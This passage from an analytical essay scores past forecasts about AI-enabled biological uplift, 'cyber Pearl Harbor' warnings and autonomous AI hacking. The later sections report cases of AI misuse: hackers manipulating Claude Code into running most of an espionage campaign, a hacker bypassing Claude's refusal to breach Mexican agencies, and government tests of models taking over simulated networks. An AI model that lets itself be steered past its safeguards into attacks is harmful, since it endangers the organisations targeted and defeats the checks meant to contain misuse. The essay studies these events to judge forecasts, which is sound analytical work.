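The outcome won't settle which estimate was better. A single year without such an epidemic would favor 0.3% over 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01, and it would take almost 60 such years to favor it by two to one. More practically, the experts claimed that precautions could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

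The second survey was mainly about the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone had seen them. Thirty were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in scored tournaments. The others were biosecurity experts and virologists. The last column below shows each group's second median divided by its first.

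| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups | – |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

This time forecasters overestimated AI. Their median forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual rate. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, even though they knew the most about the work. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this one contest doesn't prove that generalists are better forecasters.

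The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They predicted that 30% would succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual figure, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they expected AI to improve the novices' chances by only a third, a smaller proportional increase than the superforecasters predicted and close to the 40% that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. Ranking the forecasts by final success rates alone doesn't show where the virologists went wrong.

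The two errors are consistent because the surveys asked about different things. On the virology test, someone who knows the subject has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, so the model only has to answer. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, explain it, recognize a bad answer and then do the work. In the trial's AI group, 40% of participants never showed a model a picture of their experiment, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. If forecasters had seen how badly experts underestimated AI on the virology test and raised every other AI forecast to match, their forecast for the trial would have been even further off.

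After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% on the assumption that a repeat of the trial would find that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without.

They did not expect to see that soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters just surprised by a low number may keep their next predictions too close to it. These forecasts also came before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many novices had failed because of bad advice that newer models no longer give. If the next trial finds a success rate well above 7%, forecasters will have underestimated AI in biology for the second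 time.

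## Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor

Since the early 1990s, American officials and security experts have warned of a cyberattack that would cripple a country. They usually compare it to Pearl Harbor, where a surprise Japanese attack killed 2,402 people in December 1941. Several governments have had many of the skills for a damaging cyberattack for years, so the main question is whether any of them would carry out a crippling one. Warnings about biological weapons, by contrast, depend largely on whether people can acquire a difficult skill.

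The security analyst Winn Schwartau used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton of the University of Utah traced the phrase over the next 25 years. They found that its meaning stayed much the same, with speakers using it for catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Government officials did most to spread the fear, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and journalists repeated it uncritically.

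### Warnings with and without dates

In June 1996 John Deutch, the director of the CIA, told senators he didn't know whether the country would face an electronic Pearl Harbor, but he predicted "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim* (1996). That prediction has held up well, although it was unlikely to be proved wrong because it gave no date and didn't define such incidents.

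Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism and infrastructure protection at the White House, said in a speech on December 7, 1998, that if an attack came that day it would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor". He was describing how bad an attack would be, not how likely it was. The transcript, *Richard Clarke on Information Warfare Threat* (USIS Washington File, 1998), shows that he also called the phrase useful for getting people's attention. His best evidence was that two teenagers had broken into more than 20 important military computers that February, while American forces were preparing to go to the Persian Gulf, and officials had assumed Iraq was responsible. The break-in showed that the computers were badly protected, but not that an enemy planned to attack them.

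In Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005), 66% of 1,286 respondents, most of them technology experts, agreed that a "devastating attack" would hit the power grid or the country's information networks within ten years, and 11% disagreed. Pew didn't define "devastating", as SC Media's *The terrorists are coming… In ten years!* pointed out, but by the autumn of 2014 no attack had caused a long, widespread outage of the grid or the networks.

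In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Clarke and Robert Knake imagined refinery explosions, clouds of chlorine gas, colliding airliners and several thousand dead. They wrote that any of several countries could do this "today, in fifteen minutes", which is a claim about capability rather than a forecast of harm.

The most famous version came from US defense secretary Leon Panetta (2012). In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, he told business leaders that simultaneous attacks on infrastructure, combined with a physical attack, "could be" a cyber Pearl Harbor that would kill people and paralyze the nation. He pointed to Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. He said it was "a pre-9/11 moment", which suggests that such an attack was close, but he gave no date or probability.

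Five months later, US intelligence agencies published a much calmer forecast. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress there was a "remote chance" that, within two years, a major attack on critical infrastructure would cause long-term, widespread disruption, such as a regional power outage. The Pentagon reported this in *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the analysts expected most attackers to lack the necessary skills during that period, and thought Russia and China were unlikely to attack. Unlike Panetta's warning, the forecast included a deadline, odds and an example of the disruption it meant. No such attack occurred in those two years.

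That September, Clapper (2015) went further in *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, telling a House committee that the likelihood of a catastrophic attack "from any particular actor is remote at this time". He expected many small and moderate attacks whose costs would add up. His claim about catastrophic attacks is harder to score because it has no deadline and its odds apply to each attacker separately. If "remote" meant 5% for each of the four hostile states he discussed (Russia, China, Iran and North Korea), and their decisions were independent, the chance of a catastrophic attack by at least one would be about 19%.

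### The attacks that came

In June 2010, soon after Clarke and Knake's book came out, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm. American and Israeli intelligence agencies had built it to wreck the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Stuxnet proved that code could destroy machinery, even in a plant whose computers had no internet connection.

Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and to part of Kyiv for about an hour a year later. In June 2017 Russia's military intelligence agency spread a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software. It spread beyond Ukraine and crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Clarke had spoken in 1998 of an attack with the effects of a hurricane across the whole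 country. Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas two months after NotPetya, did about $125 billion of damage.

Criminals caused some of the worst disruption. In May 2021 a ransomware gang broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days and paid a $4.4 million ransom. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, held up payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country and cost its owner about $3 billion. The same year, another gang attacked a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospitals later said a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

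The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first long test of cyberattacks in a major war between states. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began, and in December 2023 hackers shut down Ukraine's largest mobile network, which had about 24 million customers. But missiles and drones did far more than hackers to black out Ukrainian cities. The cyberattack on Poland's grid in December 2025 failed to cut the power. By early December 2026, no publicly known cyberattack had matched Panetta's description.

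Another forecast nearly came true. In Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), 61% of 1,642 respondents said that by 2025 a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and its ability to defend itself. This time Pew defined the harm as significant loss of life, or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. NotPetya came closest, but its cost was at the bottom of that range and spread over many countries, so the forecast probably failed.

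The 61% is the share of people who said yes, not a probability. If everyone who said yes had 60% in mind and everyone who said no had 40%, their average forecast would be only 52%. Some answers were also muddled. One executive who answered yes wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist who also commented, came closer to what happened: he expected billions of dollars in damage to manufacturers or utilities, building up so slowly that people would accept it as another cost.

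| Warning | Deadline | Odds | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 1998 | None | None | Can't be scored |
| Expert survey, 2004 | Autumn 2014 | None, but 66% agreed | No such attack |
| Clarke and Knake, 2010 | "Today" | None | Nobody has demonstrated the full capability |
| Panetta, 2012 | None | "Could" | No such attack |
| US intelligence, 2013 | March 2015 | "Remote chance" | No such attack, as expected |
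| Expert survey, 2014 | 2025 | None, but 61% said yes | Probably not |
| US intelligence, 2015 | None | "Remote" for each attacker | No such attack |

### A looser definition

Some people think a cyber Pearl Harbor has already happened. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) gives three criteria for such an event. The attacker must aim to deter or hinder the victim, as Japan hoped to do in 1941. The attack must be damaging and unexpected, and it must rouse the public to act.

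Straub applied these tests to seven incidents. The thefts of customer data from Equifax and Marriott passed none of them, even though the Equifax theft affected 148 million people. North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures passed the test for goal, because it was meant to stop the release of a film mocking the country's leader. Stuxnet passed the tests for goal and event, but the public hardly noticed it. Only Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, with the cyberattacks that accompanied it, passed all three.

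Straub's categories are useful for planning a defense, but they are too loose for judging the warnings. By his own account, the cyberattacks were only part of what roused people over Crimea, and soldiers took the territory. Under his categories, an attack can also count as a Pearl Harbor "event" without killing anyone or breaking anything. Crimea should therefore not count as confirming a warning of thousands of deaths. Panetta set a much higher standard in his speech, and by that standard the attack he feared has not happened.

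### Why no great attack came

As early as 1998, George Smith argued in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the government's evidence was shaky and the frightening scenarios were still hypothetical. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, checked the evidence in Clarke and Knake's book and found little that the public could verify. Most of what could be verified concerned attacks that overload websites with traffic, which Clarke and Knake themselves called primitive. The book also linked a computer worm to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil. Official investigations had found no malicious software behind the American blackout and traced the Brazilian one to dirty insulators.

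Clarke and Knake anticipated the objection that attacks so far had been weak, arguing that attackers were probably saving their best weapons for a real war. That could be true, but by this reasoning even weak attacks count as evidence that attackers could carry out strong ones.

Brito and Watkins called this threat inflation, meaning that influential people raise more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compared it to the case for invading Iraq and listed people who might gain, including defense contractors seeking sales and officials seeking larger budgets. They also objected to counting every "probe" of a military network as a sign of danger, since probing is like trying a doorknob to see if it is unlocked. Panetta used the same kind of figure a year later, saying that hackers probed his department's networks millions of times a day.

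A warning is worth checking when the person giving it has a stake in it, but that stake doesn't make it false. The same applies to Brito and Watkins, who worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally opposes the kind of regulation Clarke wanted. They also accepted Stuxnet as proof of a real threat, but noted that one case isn't much evidence of how likely an attack on a power grid is.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke made a deeper objection in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He thought the people giving the warnings had shown that somebody could do great damage and assumed that somebody would. But an attacker needs something to gain. A blackout is temporary, so it changes the balance of power only if troops or bombers exploit it. Hackers also can't easily extract concessions by threatening an attack, because to be believed they may have to reveal the weakness they plan to use, and the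 victim can then fix it. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks would mostly help countries that were already strong, and would accompany ordinary military force. Russia's use of them in Ukraine fits this well.

Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, thought it safer to judge enemies by their capabilities than by their intentions. He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2012) that any country good at cyberespionage could cause something that felt like a cyber Pearl Harbor. Judging by capabilities is sensible for deciding which systems to protect, because intentions can change faster than defenses. But it is a poor way to forecast, because anyone using it would predict an attack by every country able to launch one.

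James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that Russia and China could do serious damage but wanted secrets and political leverage, and that a catastrophic attack would invite an equally catastrophic response. Criminals, he wrote, saw little money in destruction. He also thought modern economies recover faster than planners expect, as countries did under bombing in the Second World War. Lawson had used similar evidence from military history and past disasters in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* to argue that the scenarios were unrealistic.

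Lewis also wrote that for more than a decade, people had predicted every year that groups other than governments would be able to launch the most damaging attacks in "two or three years". According to Lewis, somebody later asked a man who had written an early report why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor that clearly wasn't coming. The man replied that he had hoped to scare people into action.

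Later events have weakened parts of Lewis's argument. He wrote that no one had died from a cyberattack, a claim that is hard to maintain after the London case. Ransomware has also given criminals a way to profit from disruption, though the pipeline gang said publicly that it wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society.

The argument from motives is also weakest in a war between great powers. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. This partly supports Clarke and Knake's claim that foreign hackers were preparing inside the power grid, which Brito and Watkins had dismissed as speculation. The United States has not fought China or Russia since these warnings began, so nobody knows how either would use such access in a war.

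If the chance of a crippling attack had been 10% a year since 1991, the chance of 35 years without one would be only about 2.5%. At 2% a year, it would be 49%. By itself, the peacetime record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that an attack was imminent, but almost no evidence against a small yearly risk that would still justify spending on defense.

### Whether defense and deterrence worked

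People who gave the warnings can reply that the warnings prompted the investment and deterrence that prevented the attack. Panetta said his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity and getting better at identifying attackers so it could hold them accountable. Some of the respondents who told Pew Research Center in 2014 that no major attack would come expected better security and fear of retaliation to limit the damage.

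Lewis's own account supports the part about deterrence, since he thought fear of American retaliation held attackers back. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid repeatedly but is not known to have blacked out any part of the United States. However, American military power, including nuclear weapons, would have made an attack dangerous for the attacker even if nobody had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor.

There is also some evidence that defense works. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders, with help from foreign companies, stopped an attack on electrical substations that officials said could have cut power to about two million people. Panetta's warning is harder to credit with protecting America. He said the country would remain vulnerable unless Congress passed a cybersecurity law, but the bill he supported failed in the Senate a month later, and the Obama administration issued voluntary standards instead.

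### Elections and crime

Lawson and Middleton argued in C4ISRNET in 2019 that the warnings had done harm, because years of doom scenarios had focused officials on the wrong threat. In 2016 Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails to influence the US presidential election. That operation was nothing like an attack on the power grid. Lawson and Middleton quoted Lewis, who said the country had built a "cyber Maginot Line" around its infrastructure that opponents went around, as Germany went around France's border forts in 1940.

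The charge is plausible, but Clapper's 2015 statement doesn't fit it well. He rejected the doom scenario, yet he didn't mention elections or ransomware, even though he mentioned Russian propaganda operations and discussed cybercriminals at length. Analysts who had stopped expecting a single catastrophic attack still didn't foresee two of the most important threats of the next few years. Lawson and Middleton also don't show that officials would have protected the election better if they had worried less about the power grid.

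According to Center for Inquiry (2006), Clarke persuaded President Clinton to create a single center to deal with both terrorists and hackers, which then used increases in its counterterrorism funding to hire FBI agents for hacking cases. If this second-hand account is right, fear of an electronic Pearl Harbor drew resources away from counterterrorism shortly before September 11. Clarke had also been warning about al-Qaeda, however.

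The focus on infrastructure looks less like a mistake if criminal attacks are counted. Panetta had asked for basic security standards at power plants, water treatment plants and gas pipelines. The government made cybersecurity rules for major pipelines mandatory only in 2021, after a criminal gang forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down.

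## Warnings that AI would hack on its own

A serious cyberattack usually takes skilled people, which limits how many attacks a government or gang can carry out. Some experts have warned that AI will do this work instead. An AI system that could break into a network and steal data on its own would let attackers hit many more targets at once, and people who know little about hacking could use it too.

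In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven machines attacked each other's programs and repaired their own without human help. The winning machine, Mayhem, then played against teams of human hackers and came last. In February 2018, 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions published a report on malicious uses of AI that looked about five years ahead. Criminals could then send either a crude fraudulent email to millions of people or a carefully tailored one to a few, and the researchers expected AI to let them send tailored emails on a large scale.

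ChatGPT, which made tailored fraud cheap, came out three months before those five years were up. Microsoft has since found that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails (which trick people into giving away passwords) if AI wrote them, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. The 2018 researchers were right about how AI would help criminals, though they may have expected it slightly too soon.

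### What British analysts expected

Britain's NCSC has made the clearest dated forecasts, using the fixed vocabulary of the Probability Yardstick. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years. The agency thought AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving methods attackers already had. It expected AI to help most with phishing and researching targets, and very little with moving from one computer to another inside a network. It also assumed that nobody would make a breakthrough in "transformative" AI during the period.

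The forecast that attacks would increase was easy to get right and is hard to score, because attacks were already increasing. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), a Financial Times article, gives counts of extortion attacks from the security firm Orange Cyberdefense. They rose from roughly 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, or about 36% a year. The firm counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of 10,000 for the year, which would be 41% more than in 2025. The growth rate barely changed while AI models improved enormously. Orange's researchers also found that AI had not run any of the 2026 attacks on its own, though some attackers may have used AI tools.

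Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. The count of such attacks would rise as existing attackers adopted AI, even if they attacked no more often. The British analysts were probably right that AI added something, but nobody has measured how much.

The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%. The analysts wrote that skilled people would need to stay involved, but they also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

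### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Six months later a company reported something close to what the analysts had called unlikely. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers misused the company's own model, Claude. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), they manipulated Claude Code, a tool for programmers, into doing 80–90% of the work of the intrusions, from studying the targets to collecting data to steal. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they broke into only a small number.

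The campaign did not refute the British forecast, since people still did 10–20% of the work. The analysts had also said that skilled attackers would "almost certainly" keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack. But a small human share limits attackers less than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. A team that has to do only a fifth of the work can run five times as many intrusions with the same staff, and a team that does a tenth can run ten times as many. (This assumes that the human share takes time in proportion. If people kept the hardest and slowest jobs for themselves, the gain would be smaller.)

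An author at CSIS, the Washington think tank, was still skeptical after this. The author's 2026 paper called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and described the recent breach of nine Mexican government agencies as more typical. In that breach, a single capable hacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and speed up the work, but directed every stage. Claude refused at first, but within 40 minutes the hacker had bypassed the refusal and started the live attack. The case supports the claim that AI still needed a human to direct it, but it also shows that one capable hacker using AI was enough to breach nine agencies.

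### The 32-step test

Tests can show what AI can do before any attacker tries it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. For one test it built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could easily be luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts,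 which no model had done before. Cooling Tower includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery.

The networks were easier targets than most real ones because they were small and had no defenders watching them. Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once inside, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

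A 30% success rate is still a serious danger if attackers can try often. An attacker who used the model against ten such networks would expect to take over three, and could ignore the seven failures unless the victims noticed and traced them. Many real organizations are also badly defended. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

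### Whether the 2025 forecast failed

By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using AI agents that needed much less supervision. The agents came from software that security teams use to test their own defenses. On December 5 the FBI warned that hackers were using such tools against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world. The FBI named no victims, but it said that the campaigns had been going on since at least October and that the tools automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

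Switzerland's cyber agency had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which got in, according to Constantin (2026) in *Swiss cyber chief*. Three of the targets ran critical infrastructure, and two of those attacks succeeded but caused no major outages. Two days earlier, the agency had said that every attack it knew of had worked. Italy's cyber response team described campaigns in which several agents worked in parallel and broke into large numbers of systems within a few hours, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own*.

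These attacks seem to have been fully or almost fully automated, but they were not the *advanced* attacks that the British forecast was about. The Swiss agency said the agents got in through easily guessed passwords and known flaws. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said that none of the weaknesses was new. It also said that the tools made attackers faster and more persistent at lower cost, but gave them no new abilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

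So the forecast had not failed by early December 2026, but only because it was limited to "advanced" attacks, a term the analysts didn't define. A forecast that fully automated attacks of any kind were unlikely would have been wrong. The deadline is also unclear, since "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

It may not hold under the longer deadline. On December 1 the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that AISI had planted no flaw for the models to find. Solving such a network is closer to an advanced attack than guessing passwords is, though the models did it in a laboratory.

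| Forecast | Made in | Odds | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2024 | Almost certain (95% or more) | January 2026 | Probably true, but nobody has measured AI's share |
| Only attackers with expertise, good data and money will make sophisticated use of AI | January 2024 | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2025 | Mostly true, as far as anyone has reported |
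| AI hacking tools will spread to more states and criminals | May 2025 | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2027 | True |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | May 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | 2027 | No clear public case, but simpler automated attacks have happened |

If the last forecast comes true, its Brier score will be between 0.06 and 0.12. If it doesn't, the score will be between 0.42 and 0.56, which is poor but not disastrous for a single forecast. One failure would be only weak evidence that the analysts were badly calibrated.

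They deserve more credit for the third forecast. In 2025 they expected criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, and then offer the results to less skilled hackers. The attacks of autumn 2026 were very similar to what they had described. According to the NCSC, attackers combined security-testing software with cheap models that anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers.

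### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also measures how quickly models improve. It gives each of its shorter hacking tasks a length, which is the time a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, it was 16 minutes. The doubling time $d$ is the number of months in which the best models' horizon doubles. If the horizon starts at $H_0$, then after $t$ months it is

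$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would have taken 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. About six months separated Sonnet 4.5 from Mythos Preview. (The comparison is rough, because a single model need not lie on the trend line.)

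Six long tasks are very few, and AISI has timed only a handful of people on them. Across the whole set, experts did just over a third of the tasks, and the lengths of the others are estimates. The trend also depends on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them only changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI caps how much text a model can process on each task to compare old models with new ones, but this makes the new ones look weaker than they are. Without the cap, the new models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

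METR's data on ordinary programming tasks give a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months, so the rapid growth is probably not a result of AISI's choice of tasks. But AISI says its curve is not a prediction, and it has revised its estimates. A forecast of when AI would manage eight-hour hacking tasks would have been years too late if based on the November estimate, and more than a year too late if based on the February one.

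### The argument about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could fix their software first. Skeptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

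The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a model can do. Comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 was a better argument, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why it was misleading. Some people compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview instead of the stronger one that companies received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the scores couldn't show which was better.

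Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Forecasters had also made year-ahead predictions about one of them, Cybench. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index mainly measures how well models exploit flaws, which means turning a known weakness in a program into a way of attacking it. The benchmarks include AISI's tests, so the result is not fully independent evidence of the jump that AISI saw.

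Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump there is weaker. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations had also started spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

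One program can't settle the question either, because people had already searched it so thoroughly that it may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, and concluded that the warnings about it were not just hype.

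Holding back a model delays access to its abilities only until someone else releases one as good. AISI found that the best open-weight model in June 2026, which anyone could download, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Earlier open models had been 6 to 10 months behind. If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, though Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend that matching it might take longer.

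### The large attack expected in 2026

Warnings about harm were vaguer than those about capability. In early 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". One person who had heard about the coming models said that such an attack could happen that year. Anthropic's warning could be correct even if an attack remained unlikely. If the chance had been 1% without the new models, a fivefold increase would bring it to only 5%.

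In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In September, software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November there was still no comparable rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. Three weeks later the NCSC reported its marked rise and dated it from September. If that is right, the rise began about three months after the alliance's warning, and officials took about two more months to notice it. However, the rise was in ordinary break-ins, a smaller change than the transformation the alliance had warned of.

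The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a forecasting question with specific criteria. The attack had to make substantial use of AI and disrupt critical infrastructure in one of the G20's 19 member countries before July 1, 2026. A government agency, major technology or security company, or similar authority also had to link it to a state. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined estimate was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

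The crowd's Brier score of 0.0016 is excellent but weak evidence of foresight, because it is based on the 4% estimate made just before the question closed, when almost no time remained and nobody had reported such an attack. The crowd's December 2025 estimate, made with six months to go, would be a better test.

The "no" may also reflect what became public more than what happened. Some of the conditions were easy to meet. An outage of two hours or a loss of $1 million was enough, and AI-written phishing emails counted as substantial use of AI. Britain had 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, and the NCSC traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly. If that share held, there were about 150 state-linked incidents in five months in one G20 country. Some may have met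 the conditions without anyone announcing it.

This problem could get worse as AI spreads, because investigators often identify hackers by how they write and program, and CSIS points out that AI can erase these traces. As states use AI more, a forecasting question that requires both heavy use of AI and a named state therefore becomes harder to resolve as "yes".

Criminals and spies still did a great deal of damage in 2026. Wilson reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest robbery in history, and got into the control systems of American water utilities. Others raised the temperature of hundreds of supermarket freezers across Europe. The early-2026 warnings, however, were about attacks that AI made possible. The Binance theft could be called a large-scale attack, but its size doesn't show that AI was necessary for it.

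AI may soon play a larger role in attacks on industrial equipment, which used to take specialists months to plan. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos asked 10 models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced did so in only 18% to 32%. The models didn't have to carry out the plans. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The company also sells protection for such systems.

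The most disruptive events of November 2026 were apparently outages that no attacker had caused. Microsoft's email stopped working in 70 countries, all American air traffic was grounded for a time, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. US officials blamed rushed software updates, which organizations were installing because AI was finding flaws faster than they could safely fix them. Warnings about AI and hacking had concentrated on what attackers would do with the flaws, and a forecast that counted only attacks would have missed these outages, which came from defenders' updates.

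Newer warnings are more dramatic. According to Wilson, Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This capability forecast covers March to September 2027 and, like his testimony about biological weapons, gives no probability. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, thinks such scenarios distract people from the AI-assisted crime and espionage already happening. Wilson reports that Lee considers the present threat less dire than the most frightening predictions but more serious than the public generally understands.

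## Year-ahead forecasts of AI progress

Many recent warnings about biology and hacking depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve in general. Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate was about the systems he expected in two or three years, and the NCSC's 2024 forecasts about hacking assumed no breakthrough in AI. An expert who understands viruses or computer networks well can still give a bad warning by misjudging how good AI models will be.

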